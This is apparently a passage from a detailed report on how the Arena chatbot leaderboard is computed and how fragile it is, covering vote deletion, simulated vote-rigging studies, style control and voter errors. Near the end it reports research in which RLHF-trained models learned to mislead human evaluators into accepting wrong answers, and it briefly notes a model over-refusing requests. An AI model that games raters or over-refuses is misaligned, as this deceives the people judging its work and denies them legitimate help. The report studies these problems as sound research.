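| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1,501–1,513 | 3–10 |

Two models have intervals entirely above that of Claude Opus 5.5, so its best possible rank is third. Gemini 4 Carbon could be as low as third, because the intervals of Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder both extend above 1,516. Spreads are much wider for models with few votes. One model from the research institute Ai2 had only 819 votes and an interval of ±21, so its rank could be anything from 225 to 295.

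The rule is cautious. Muse Wonder's interval overlaps Gemini 4 Carbon's by a single point, so its spread includes first place. But the gap between them is 15 points with an uncertainty of about 12, so a direct comparison would put Gemini 4 Carbon ahead. Some caution makes sense, because 427 models form about 91,000 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing every pair at the 95% level would produce about 4,500 false differences. Chiang and colleagues note that guaranteeing the whole ranking at once strictly requires wider intervals than guaranteeing single scores.

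Arena's founding paper gave each model only its best possible rank, so models that the votes did not separate could share first place. Under that rule, the first three models in the table would all rank first. Since November 2025, each model has had its own rank, and the column beside it shows the uncertainty. The new layout contains more information, but anyone who quotes only the raw rank reports a distinction that the votes may not support.

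### Which models meet, and how much each vote counts

A vote between two closely matched models helps settle their order, so it is more informative than another win for a 2026 model over a 2023 one. Chiang and colleagues designed a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation based on real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for random pairing. The saving was small for estimating model strengths, 16,400 votes against 17,200, because every battle already provides some information about models outside it.

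Arena's policy of April 2026 is simpler. Publicly available models are usually equally likely to be selected, but new and leading ones get extra battles. At least one model in each battle must be publicly available, and both must be in at least 20% of battles. A new model joins the list only after its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

Uneven pairing biases the scores only when the Bradley–Terry formula is not exactly right. The scores are then a compromise, influenced most by the pairs that meet most often. In the three-model example, if A and C met 1,000 times instead of 100 and still split their votes evenly, the fitted gaps would shrink from 23 points to about 3, although no pair's win rate would have changed. Arena corrects for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair meets, which restores the 23 points. However, this gives the few votes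 from a rare pairing a large influence, which makes the scores noisier. Arena's intervals widened when it improved the weighting in July 2025.

According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the company sets the sampling probabilities. The mathematics in Arena's founding paper supports this only if every pair of models has some chance of being matched. A model that Arena retired in 2023 can't be matched with one released in 2026, so there are no battles between them to reweight. Reweighting also doesn't correct for who votes or what they ask.

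### What the method assumes

The formula gives each model a single strength for all topics and voters. GPT-4's win rate against Llama-2-70b-chat was 53.3% on film recommendations and 96.7% on programming games in Python, which correspond to gaps of about 23 and nearly 600 points on Arena's scale. The second gap is very rough because each topic had only 30 prompts, but no single gap could describe both topics. An equal mix of the two kinds of prompt would give a win rate of 75% and a gap of about 190 points, and a different mix would give a different gap.

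Giving each model a single strength also rules out circular or nearly circular preferences. If A wins at least half its battles against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. Statisticians call this strong stochastic transitivity. The three-model example violates it, since A should have beaten C at least 60% of the time.

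The votes must also be a fair sample of the battles that the score is meant to describe. This depends on which prompts people submit and which votes Arena keeps. In July 2025 the company began to discard most repeats of very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also began to discard conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%. It now also takes battles from direct chats, which has shifted the mix towards longer and harder prompts and more coding. Developers who test several private variants and publish only the best one also break the assumption of a fair sample.

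Arena can correct for some distortions when it fits the model strengths, by adding a term to the difference in strengths. In battles taken from direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. It added a term for each effect to keep both out of the estimated strengths. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents by people's votes on their data analyses, includes a similar term for position. Style control works the same way for length and formatting. Arena can use such terms to correct only for things it has recorded.

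Finally, battles must link all the models together, directly or through other models. If the models fell into two groups that had never met, adding 100 points to every model in one group would not change the prediction for any battle that took place, so the votes could not show how the groups compare. A model that has won all its battles also has no finite best estimate, because raising its strength always makes its record more likely. Programmers usually prevent this with a small penalty on extreme strengths. A few models connecting two groups are enough to produce scores, but every comparison between the groups then depends on those few models. The 80% win rate of Gemini 4 Carbon over the GPT-4 of March 2023 is probably a comparison of this kind, inferred through a chain of models that overlapped on the site over three years.

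## How few votes can change the order?

Deleting two votes from one set of 57,477 that Arena published put a different model first. The confidence intervals for Arena's scores allow for chance, but they do not show whether a few unusual votes decided the order, whether voters clicked without reading, or whether somebody voted in order to raise or lower a model's rank.

### Finding the votes that matter most

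Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every possibility is impractical. There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove just two votes from the dataset, and each would require recalculating the scores.

Their shortcut starts with the gap in score between two models, such as first and second. For every vote, they calculate how quickly the gap would change if that vote counted for slightly less. Surprising votes have the most effect. If the Bradley–Terry scores give a model a 90% chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by 0.1 and a loss by 0.9, so the loss affects the score nine times as much. A vote also has more effect when few other votes involve the same models. The researchers add up these estimates to find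 the set of votes whose removal should shrink the gap most, then delete those votes and fit the scores again.

Because of that last step, every change they report really happens. The search can still miss some changes, because several votes may matter together even if none stands out alone. The search takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

The top two models were versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023 and January 2024. The paper is inconsistent about which one led, but it lists both deleted votes as losses for the January version, so removing them must have moved that version from second to first. In one battle, a voter asked how to package Python code and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. In the other, a student asked for ideas for C++ projects and preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.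 When the team showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer each time.

Huang and colleagues ran the same search on other preference data and, for comparison, on sports results:

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that changed first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
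| Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, expert raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The MT-Bench ranking, which covers 80 questions and six models in this data, was much sturdier than Arena's. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert raters, mostly graduate students, and its carefully designed questions may explain this. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was still far sturdier than Arena's when an LLM judge replaced them.

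The percentages also exaggerate the difference between Arena and MT-Bench. Arena's votes are spread over 64 models, so the average model took part in about 1,800 votes, compared with about 1,100 on MT-Bench. Every deleted Arena vote involved at least one of the models that changed places, and votes between other models mainly add to the total. When the team removed the second- to fifth-placed models from Arena's data, which left a wider gap below the leader, changing first place took 63 deletions, not far from MT-Bench's 92. Much of MT-Bench's robustness therefore probably comes from a wider gap at the top.

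The LLM judge's ranking was harder to change than the human one at the top of Arena's list but easier on MT-Bench, so neither kind of ranking was consistently more fragile.

### A close race or a wrong winner?

This doesn't show that Arena had the wrong leader, because the search deleted only votes that had gone against the runner-up. The leader presumably had some strange losses too, and deleting those would have extended its lead. Someone who read every battle and removed the careless votes on both sides might have put either model first.

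The deletions do show how close the race was. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. Deleting that many votes at random typically moves a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, the usual size of the error from having a limited number of votes. The order flipped in 23 trials, so the gap must have been even smaller than that. A new set of the same number of votes would have been almost equally likely to put either version first. In the other eight datasets, random deletion never changed the leader.

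The basketball result also suggests that a ranking can be this fragile because the two best competitors are almost equal, even when the judging is flawless. The score decides a basketball game, rather than anyone's taste, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team.

Using confidence intervals to assign ranks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Arena's older rule let models share first place, and deleting 29 votes changed which models did. Any rule with a sharp cut-off has this weakness, since some model may lie very close to it.

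Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes. If two votes can change the order of the models, the exact setting of such a filter can change it too, even if nobody intends it to.

### Adding votes, reversing them and removing a model

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to adding votes, reversing votes and removing whole models. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed the leader with five deletions, nine additions or three reversals. Reversing votes took the fewest changes because each reversal removes a loss and adds a win.

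They deleted five votes, compared with two in the earlier study, and for web development they deleted 179, compared with 18. Neither method is guaranteed to find the smallest set, and the teams may have fitted the scores differently, for example in how they handled ties. Each count is therefore an upper limit on the number of deletions needed under one particular way of calculating the ranking.

The nine additions show that pairings matter as well as votes. In that test, the researchers chose only which models met, and the higher-rated model always won. So whoever arranges the battles has some influence over a close race, even if every vote is honest. They would have less control in real battles, where the higher-rated model sometimes loses.

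Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, though they used a quick approximation to calculate the intervals.

The team reversed 30 votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, and by their measure of agreement only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. They count this as a lack of robustness, but more than 99% of pairs kept their order after a deliberate attack, so the ranking seems robust enough to tell strong models from weak ones.

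Removing a whole model had a much larger effect. Removing the most influential one took out 6.2% of the votes and changed the ranks of 28 other models, at least one of them by ten places. The researchers compare this to a site retiring a model. However, a site can retire a model without deleting its old votes, and Arena still lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

### Voters who do not read

Some people use Arena mainly for free access to AI models and may vote at random to move on. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) estimated how such votes could affect the ranks of three models by treating the same public votes as the truth and replacing some with random choices. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13B rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7B fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7B stayed 21st.

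These shifts look more like noise than a consistent effect. With 5% random votes, Llama-2-13B had *fallen* two places. Random votes should leave the expected order unchanged, but they narrow the gaps between models. A model that wins 60% of its battles among careful voters wins 59% if a tenth of the votes are random. The gap shrinks by about a tenth, so Arena would need roughly 23% more votes to separate two closely matched models with the same confidence.

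Nobody knows how many of Arena's votes are careless. Surge AI, a data company with a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Choosing between two answers by coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement, so the figure, taken literally, means that voters did no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley check, in which voters usually agreed with experts, even allowing for the larger gaps between the models in that check. Surge AI may have applied a stricter standard, counted ties as disagreements or looked at an unusual set of votes.

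Careless votes are also hard to remove, because careful people disagree too. A filter that excluded voters for disagreeing with others would exclude them as well. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to rate answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students' agreement, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 100 is perfect, ranged from −12 to 27, depending on which models and which quality they were rating.

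Zhao and colleagues see more promise in comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This method needs many votes from each person. They also suggest asking voters to give reasons, which might discourage careless clicking. But most battles already end without a vote, and the extra work could lead to even fewer votes.

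### Votes cast to move a model

Vote rigging means casting votes to move a chosen model up or down, whatever the quality of the answers. Because battles hide the models' names, a rigger first has to recognise which model wrote an answer. Two teams studied vote rigging in January 2025 by simulating attacks on copies of Arena's voting record.

The first study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), came from researchers at Google, Berkeley and other institutions, including members of Arena's team. They could identify most of the 22 models they tested with more than 95% accuracy. In their simulation, it took about 700 votes to move the second-placed model to first, and about 3,100 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Models at the bottom of the table have fewer votes, and moving one of them up four places took about 380.

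Arena chooses which models appear in each battle, so a rigger has to go through many battles that don't include the model they are targeting. Casting those 700 votes took about 45,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that a rigger can also use battles that don't include the chosen model. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the strengths together, so a vote between two other models can affect the chosen model's rank. The paper reports that exploiting this can improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes, on top of about 1.7 million existing ones.

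Larger gains took far more votes. With 20,000 new votes, models rose by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the rigger voted only in battles involving the chosen model. These figures assume that the rigger always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues tested the live site with a program that submitted 100 prompts and votes, and Arena's bot checks did not stop it. The program voted "tie" every time to avoid contaminating the data. About 20% of the answers came from two versions of Yi-Lightning, a model released two days later, which suggests that Arena was showing it unusually often. New models are easier targets because they appear more often and have fewer honest votes to outweigh dishonest ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Arena,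 warns that developers could rig the vote more easily because Arena tells them when testing of their models begins and which code names it uses.

### What the defences add to the cost

The Google and Berkeley team divided the cost of an attack into three parts:

cost = accounts × price per account + prompts × price per prompt + one-off cost of learning to recognise the model

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing for prompts. The team estimated the total cost at about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the model.

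Arena already had some defenses when the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024. It used bot protection from the security company Cloudflare, limited voting, checked for abnormal voters, and discarded votes when a model revealed its name. Arena then worked with the researchers on further measures, including logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists reCAPTCHA among the safeguards in place by April 2025, along with vote limits for each network address and a filter for repeated prompts.

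Voting limits force a rigger to use more accounts, and logins make each account more expensive. The team estimated that each prompt would cost a rigger about $2.20 if Arena refused all repeated prompts. At that price, the 45,000 prompts needed to move the second-placed model to first place would cost about $99,000. A developer might pay much less, because it has other ways to recognise its own model.

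Statistical checks can catch crude rigging. The site calculates how likely a voter's choices would be if they voted like everyone else, and flags voters whose choices are too improbable. A rigger who imitates normal voting in most battles is harder to catch. The team suggests publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who votes to match them can be detected. Larger alterations make detection easier but the published ranking less accurate.

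Min and colleagues, who had warned Arena in September 2024, tried discarding votes that contradict the existing scores. Their strictest filter ignored a model's win if the scores had given it less than a 30% chance of winning. This cut the rigger's average gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7. But it would also discard honest upsets, probably including the two votes that decided first place in the deletion study. Because the filter removes only wins by the weaker model, it would make strong models look stronger than voters find them.

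These simulations are almost two years old, and Arena's text ranking has since grown to 9.2 million votes. The larger total gives less protection than it might seem to, because the votes are spread across more models. The average model appeared in about 26,000 votes in the data used for the simulations and has now appeared in about 43,000. A new model can still join the list with little more than 1,000 votes.

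### Betting on first place

Developers have a reason to want their models ranked higher, and betting gives people with no connection to any developer a motive too. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events, about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet will settle on the model at the top of Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Castle sells bot detection and so benefits from alarm about bots, but the rules of other Polymarket bets also name Arena as the source for their results.

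The sums traded vary widely. Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30*, a page of Polymarket data from 2025, shows $135,000 of trading by 502 people. That bet depended on which company had the highest Arena score without style control, with ties broken alphabetically by company name. Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31* lists $1.88 million of trading on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. These totals count repeated trades, so they overstate what someone rigging the ranking could win.

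Bets like these can depend on the order of two nearly equal models at a particular minute, which is what votes determine least reliably. Under the 2025 rules, even the smallest lead would have decided the payout, regardless of confidence intervals.

Rigging can be profitable even if it might fail. In Castle's example, it raises the chance of winning a bet from 20% to 70%, which adds half the payout to the bet's expected value. If the attack cost $99,000, it would break even on average with a payout of about $200,000. A market with $135,000 of trading could hardly supply that, but one with $1.88 million might.

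Rigged votes on Arena would only have to escape detection until bets on the ranking were settled, as a case from the music business illustrates. In June 2026, a surge of plays briefly put Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" at the top of Spotify's daily US chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 plays that it considered artificial and moved the song down to fourth, but the betting site Kalshi had already settled in favour of those who had bet on the song reaching number one. Castle says there is no public proof that the plays were connected to the bets, but recommends that betting sites delay settlement while a platform is still checking for fraud.

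No confirmed case of a rigged Arena ranking is publicly known. In a note in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its list. An anonymous forum user claims to have rigged votes with a script and made at least $10,000 from bets. Arena has said that its filters defeat such attacks. Nobody has published the evidence needed to check either account. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because relatively few votes can change the order in a close race and outsiders cannot inspect Arena's full voting log.

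## Do voters prefer a polished answer to a correct one?

A voter who isn't trying to rig the ranking can still vote for the wrong answer. In one Arena battle about baking, the winning model said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing model correctly explained that they differ. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the mistake with a quick calculation. Surge AI published this battle as part of its audit of 500 Arena votes. In another of its examples, the winning answer had Dorothy say a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

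Surge AI concludes that Arena's users skim for two seconds and then reward length, bold headings and emojis. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, does not explain how it picked the votes, and gives no measurements of reading time. The two battles it cites show that confident errors sometimes win, but not how often.

### What a voter can see without checking

A voter has to know the subject or look it up to tell whether an answer is right. The Berkeley students who rechecked Arena's votes needed several minutes and a search engine for each battle. But length, headings and a confident tone are visible at a glance. If a model drafts a tenant's letter to the landlord and cites a housing law by section number, the letter looks well informed, but the tenant has to search to learn whether the section exists.

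Judging an answer by its appearance is often reasonable. A long, orderly answer may well be more complete than a short one, and a voter comparing two free replies has little reason to spend five minutes on them. But length and order become less reliable signs when a model can produce them without the knowledge they usually indicate.

Two early studies tested this with answers written for the purpose. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowd workers, experts and LLM judges answers with deliberate flaws, and answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write in a more or less assertive tone. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers, so tone affected how accurate people thought an answer was. Both studies used models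 that are now several generations old.

### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top of Arena's list, level with or above models that many users considered stronger. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews its battles, particularly those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused too many requests.

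Arena's team responded in August with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates and removes the effect of features such as length and formatting on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method. For every battle, a program counts four things in each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), its headings, its passages in bold and its lists. It then turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

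(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, and the formula gives 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The program next rescales the four differences so that their effects can be compared, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

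P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄))

Here each z is one of the rescaled differences, and each w is the weight of the corresponding feature. Arena estimates the weights and the strengths a and b together, then ranks the models by strength alone to estimate how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The calculation can separate a model's strength from its style only because the model's answers vary in style. Model A sometimes writes more than model B and sometimes less, and the fit estimates the effect of length from how the votes shift between those battles. If A's answers were always longer than everyone else's by the same amount on this scale, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether A won because of length or content.

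Length mattered far more than lists, headings or bold text. Its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS used the usual rescaling, one unit of each measure is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers. An answer longer by that much gains the equivalent of 43 points on Arena's scale, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists, headings or bold text gains only 3 to 5.

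For example, if model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, A leads by about 70 points. If A's answers are longer by one unit on average, length explains about 43 of those points. After style control, A leads by 27 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of battles between answers of equal length.

The separate weights are harder to interpret than their sum. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight for lists then included some of the effect of length. The weight for any of the four features may likewise include the effect of something LMSYS didn't measure.

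### Which models moved

These are some of the ranks that LMSYS published before and after the adjustment, at a time when models could still share a place:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
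| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

The two small models fell furthest, which fits the suspicion that presentation had raised their ranks. But the leader stayed first, so a model could top the list for reasons other than style, at least as these four features measure it. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially, but in LMSYS's own rankings the model kept the same place overall and rose only one place on hard prompts.

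Style control began as an option and is now the default for text. In August 2025, Arena announced that its web search ranking would instead default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style seemed to affect those votes differently. Arena also says it uses the Bradley–Terry model partly because terms like those for style are easy to add.

Voters still seem to have these habits. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers battles from April to July 2025, reports that the weights for style had stayed fairly stable over time. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* from Scale AI, a competitor, also finds strong preferences for length and formatting among the company's own users. Scale AI adjusts its ranking for both, and for how long an answer takes to load.

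### What the adjustment misses, and what it removes by mistake

Style control can correct only for the features it measures. The first version did not include emojis or tone, and Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes a later attempt to add them. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked to be insulted.

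Those win rates do not account for the possibility that stronger models write more cheerfully, but a positive tone still helped when Arena estimated model strength and the effect of tone together. When Arena included tone and emojis in the calculation, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, which Meta had tuned to please voters, dropped, and the calmer Claude 3.7 rose. Presumably, something that the original four features did not capture had been helping the first two models and hurting Claude.

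Style control can also make the opposite error and remove credit for a real merit. Suppose two letters to the landlord are each twice as long as a plain request, one because it lists the dates when the boiler failed and the calls that went unanswered, and the other because it repeats its complaint in grander language. Style control subtracts the same amount from both, because the weight on length is an average over all battles. It therefore subtracts too much from models whose extra words help and too little from models whose extra words are padding.

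LMSYS acknowledged this problem. Working through a reasoning question step by step makes a model's answer longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute the improvement to length. Refusals could distort the weight too, because they are usually short and have no headings. When a refusal loses, the regression may attribute some of the loss to brevity.

Unlike records of past votes, an experiment could settle whether padding an answer affects how people vote. Researchers could take an answer, write a longer version that adds no information, and randomly choose which version each voter sees. Any difference in votes would then come from the padding. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

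If an LLM judge replaced the voters, the ranking would still reflect tastes, but different ones. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Arena votes on up to 5,000 prompts with the verdicts of six LLM judges. Voters gave more weight to length and to creative, engaging writing than any of the judges did, while the judges gave more weight to bold text. An earlier study had found that LLM judges favour long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues think the difference probably comes from method, since they analysed single comparisons and the earlier study used totals for whole models.

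Voters and judges showed no reliable difference on technical prompts, but the sample was smaller there, so a real gap could have gone unnoticed. If the result holds, voters and judges differ mainly on requests with no single right answer, such as a birthday poem, where preferring the livelier reply is a matter of taste rather than a mistake.

### When one answer is right and the other is wrong

Style control shows that presentation affects votes, but not whether it outweighs correctness. Testing that requires battles in which one answer is right and the other wrong. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, looked for them in 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. Among 8,035 prompts labelled as mathematics, they found 2,773 with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the replies, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models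 agreed.

In 23% of these battles, exactly one reply was correct, and voters picked it 74% of the time, much better than chance. The wrong reply won at most 26% of the time, since some of the remaining votes may have been ties. Voters made their mistakes on the problems that take the most work to check, which involve complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots.

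The true rate may be somewhat lower than 74%. Jung and colleagues kept only battles on which two language models agreed, which may have excluded harder problems, where voters are more likely to make mistakes. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A voter can redo a calculation but would have to look up a claim about medieval trade.

Both replies were correct in 67% of the battles, and voters still chose a winner in 56% of those. They may have had good reasons, because one correct explanation can be clearer than another. A language model labeled 50% of the winning replies as notably concise and 48% as giving extra detail, so length was not an obvious reason. Some choices look arbitrary. The dataset contains more than 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of those.

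These rates make it possible to estimate how much correctness affects a ranking. Suppose one model answers 90% of mathematics questions correctly and another 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Exactly one of them will be right in 26% of battles, close to the 23% that Jung and colleagues found. If voters pick the right answer in 74% of those battles and split evenly in the rest, the more accurate model wins 52.4% of all battles, which gives it a lead of about 17 points.

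If voters never made a mistake, the lead would still grow only to about 35 points, less than the 43 points that LMSYS estimated a typical advantage in length was worth. **A ranking can therefore reward polish more than accuracy even when most voters recognise the right answer.** Two good models rarely differ in whether they are right, but their answers differ in presentation almost every time, so presentation can decide many more votes.

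This comparison is rough because the weight for length comes from 2024 data on all kinds of prompts, and length may matter less in mathematics. But it shows why style control is useful even though it doesn't help voters notice errors. Removing the 43 points due to length from the scores makes a 17-point difference in accuracy much easier to see.

Correctness already affects the rankings in some categories. The Chinese model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall in the same dataset but first in mathematics, where its answers were the fourth most accurate. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three reached the top five for processing and analysing data. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain those votes, and the explanation it generated cited Claude's precision with structured data. This is only a guess at what the voters thought, but layout alone seems unlikely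 to have lifted three models that far in one category.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Answers that draw on web searches have another visible sign of quality, links to their sources. These links should make an answer easier to check, but a voter who doesn't open them can't tell whether they support its claims.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on such answers through Arena. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them. The HH dataset's raters had made a similar mistake with dead links.

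The four features in style control do not include citations, so the original adjustment would not remove this advantage. Adjusting for the number of links as well would remove it, but would also penalise models whose citations are sound. Someone has to read the cited pages to tell sound citations from unsound ones, and the voters did not do this.

### Better charts or better statistics

The most recent evidence comes from *DSArena*, where users upload their own data, ask a question about it, and compare two reports written by AI agents. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The reports averaged 13 pages, so checking one properly could take hours.

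Voters could tick reasons for their choice, and did so in 1,751 comparisons. They ticked "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%. Correctness clearly mattered to them, or at least they believed they could recognise it. Claude Opus 5 led the full ranking and the votes for completeness and charts, but GPT-5.6 Sol led when the researchers counted only votes that cited accuracy.

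The researchers then ran a regression much like style control, with nine features of the reports and the work behind them. A report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning. The multiplier was 1.58 for tables and 1.59 for the time the agent had spent. Pages and words had no clear effect of their own, although the report with more words had won 68% of the raw comparisons. Longer reports seem to have won because they had more tables and more work behind them, not because people liked long text. Length on Arena may likewise be a proxy for other qualities.

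Figures and tables may be useful in themselves. To compare voters' tastes with another standard, the researchers gave 500 of the comparisons to three LLM judges. Each judge agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 70% of cases, and the judges did so in 57%. In their written explanations, the judges put more emphasis on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

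In 37 of the 500 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37, or 40.5%. Two of the judges chose it in 78% of cases and the third in 68%. In one such case, about the time until an event, the voter preferred the report with stronger charts. Two judges preferred the other report because it properly accounted for subjects whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended, and because it did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

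This is the most direct test of the question, and voters did badly on it. But with only 37 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, so voters may have been as likely to choose the correct report as the attractive one. The comparison with the judges is also partly circular, because the judges decided which report was more correct and then voted. Some judges may have been wrong about the statistics, and the users knew things about their own data that the judges did not. A stronger test would have human statisticians mark the reports without seeing the votes.

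The 37 cases are also only 7% of the sample. In the other 93%, the judges did not agree that good figures and correct analysis were in conflict, so a voter who went by the charts would often have chosen a sound report anyway. The harm such voting does to a ranking depends on how often attractive work and correct work come from different models.

### Explanations that hide the error

Models usually explain their answers, but in a study by Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Justified or Just Convincing?*, the explanations did not make students more accurate at judging whether answers were correct. The study used 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged some answers with the model's explanation and others without it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it.

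The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which could easily be due to chance. Still, the explanations did not visibly help these students, who had passed a mathematics test to take part and could presumably solve many of the problems themselves. A voter on Arena who asks a question because they don't know the answer may rely more on the explanation.

Training on preference judgements could make this worse, because a model may learn to give answers that only seem right if raters reward them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers to programming problems and to questions about long texts were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, with no training to deceive, the models did not solve the tasks any better, but people accepted wrong answers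 more often, by 24 percentage points on the texts and 18 on the programs.

Zhu and colleagues found a related effect in Tulu 3.1, a small open-weight model, by comparing versions from successive stages of its training. They used LLM judges as readers after checking that the judges agreed moderately well with the students. They then selected wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that the judges had accepted when shown only the answer. The model's explanations led the judges to reject 72% of these answers before the model was trained on preferences, and 60% afterwards.

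Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every explanation more fluent and so removes the cues that would reveal an error. Alternatively, a model that improves during training may stop making obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are harder to catch. This explanation does not fit the experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. Their result is therefore better evidence that the training itself makes errors harder to catch, though it comes from older models than those now on Arena's list.

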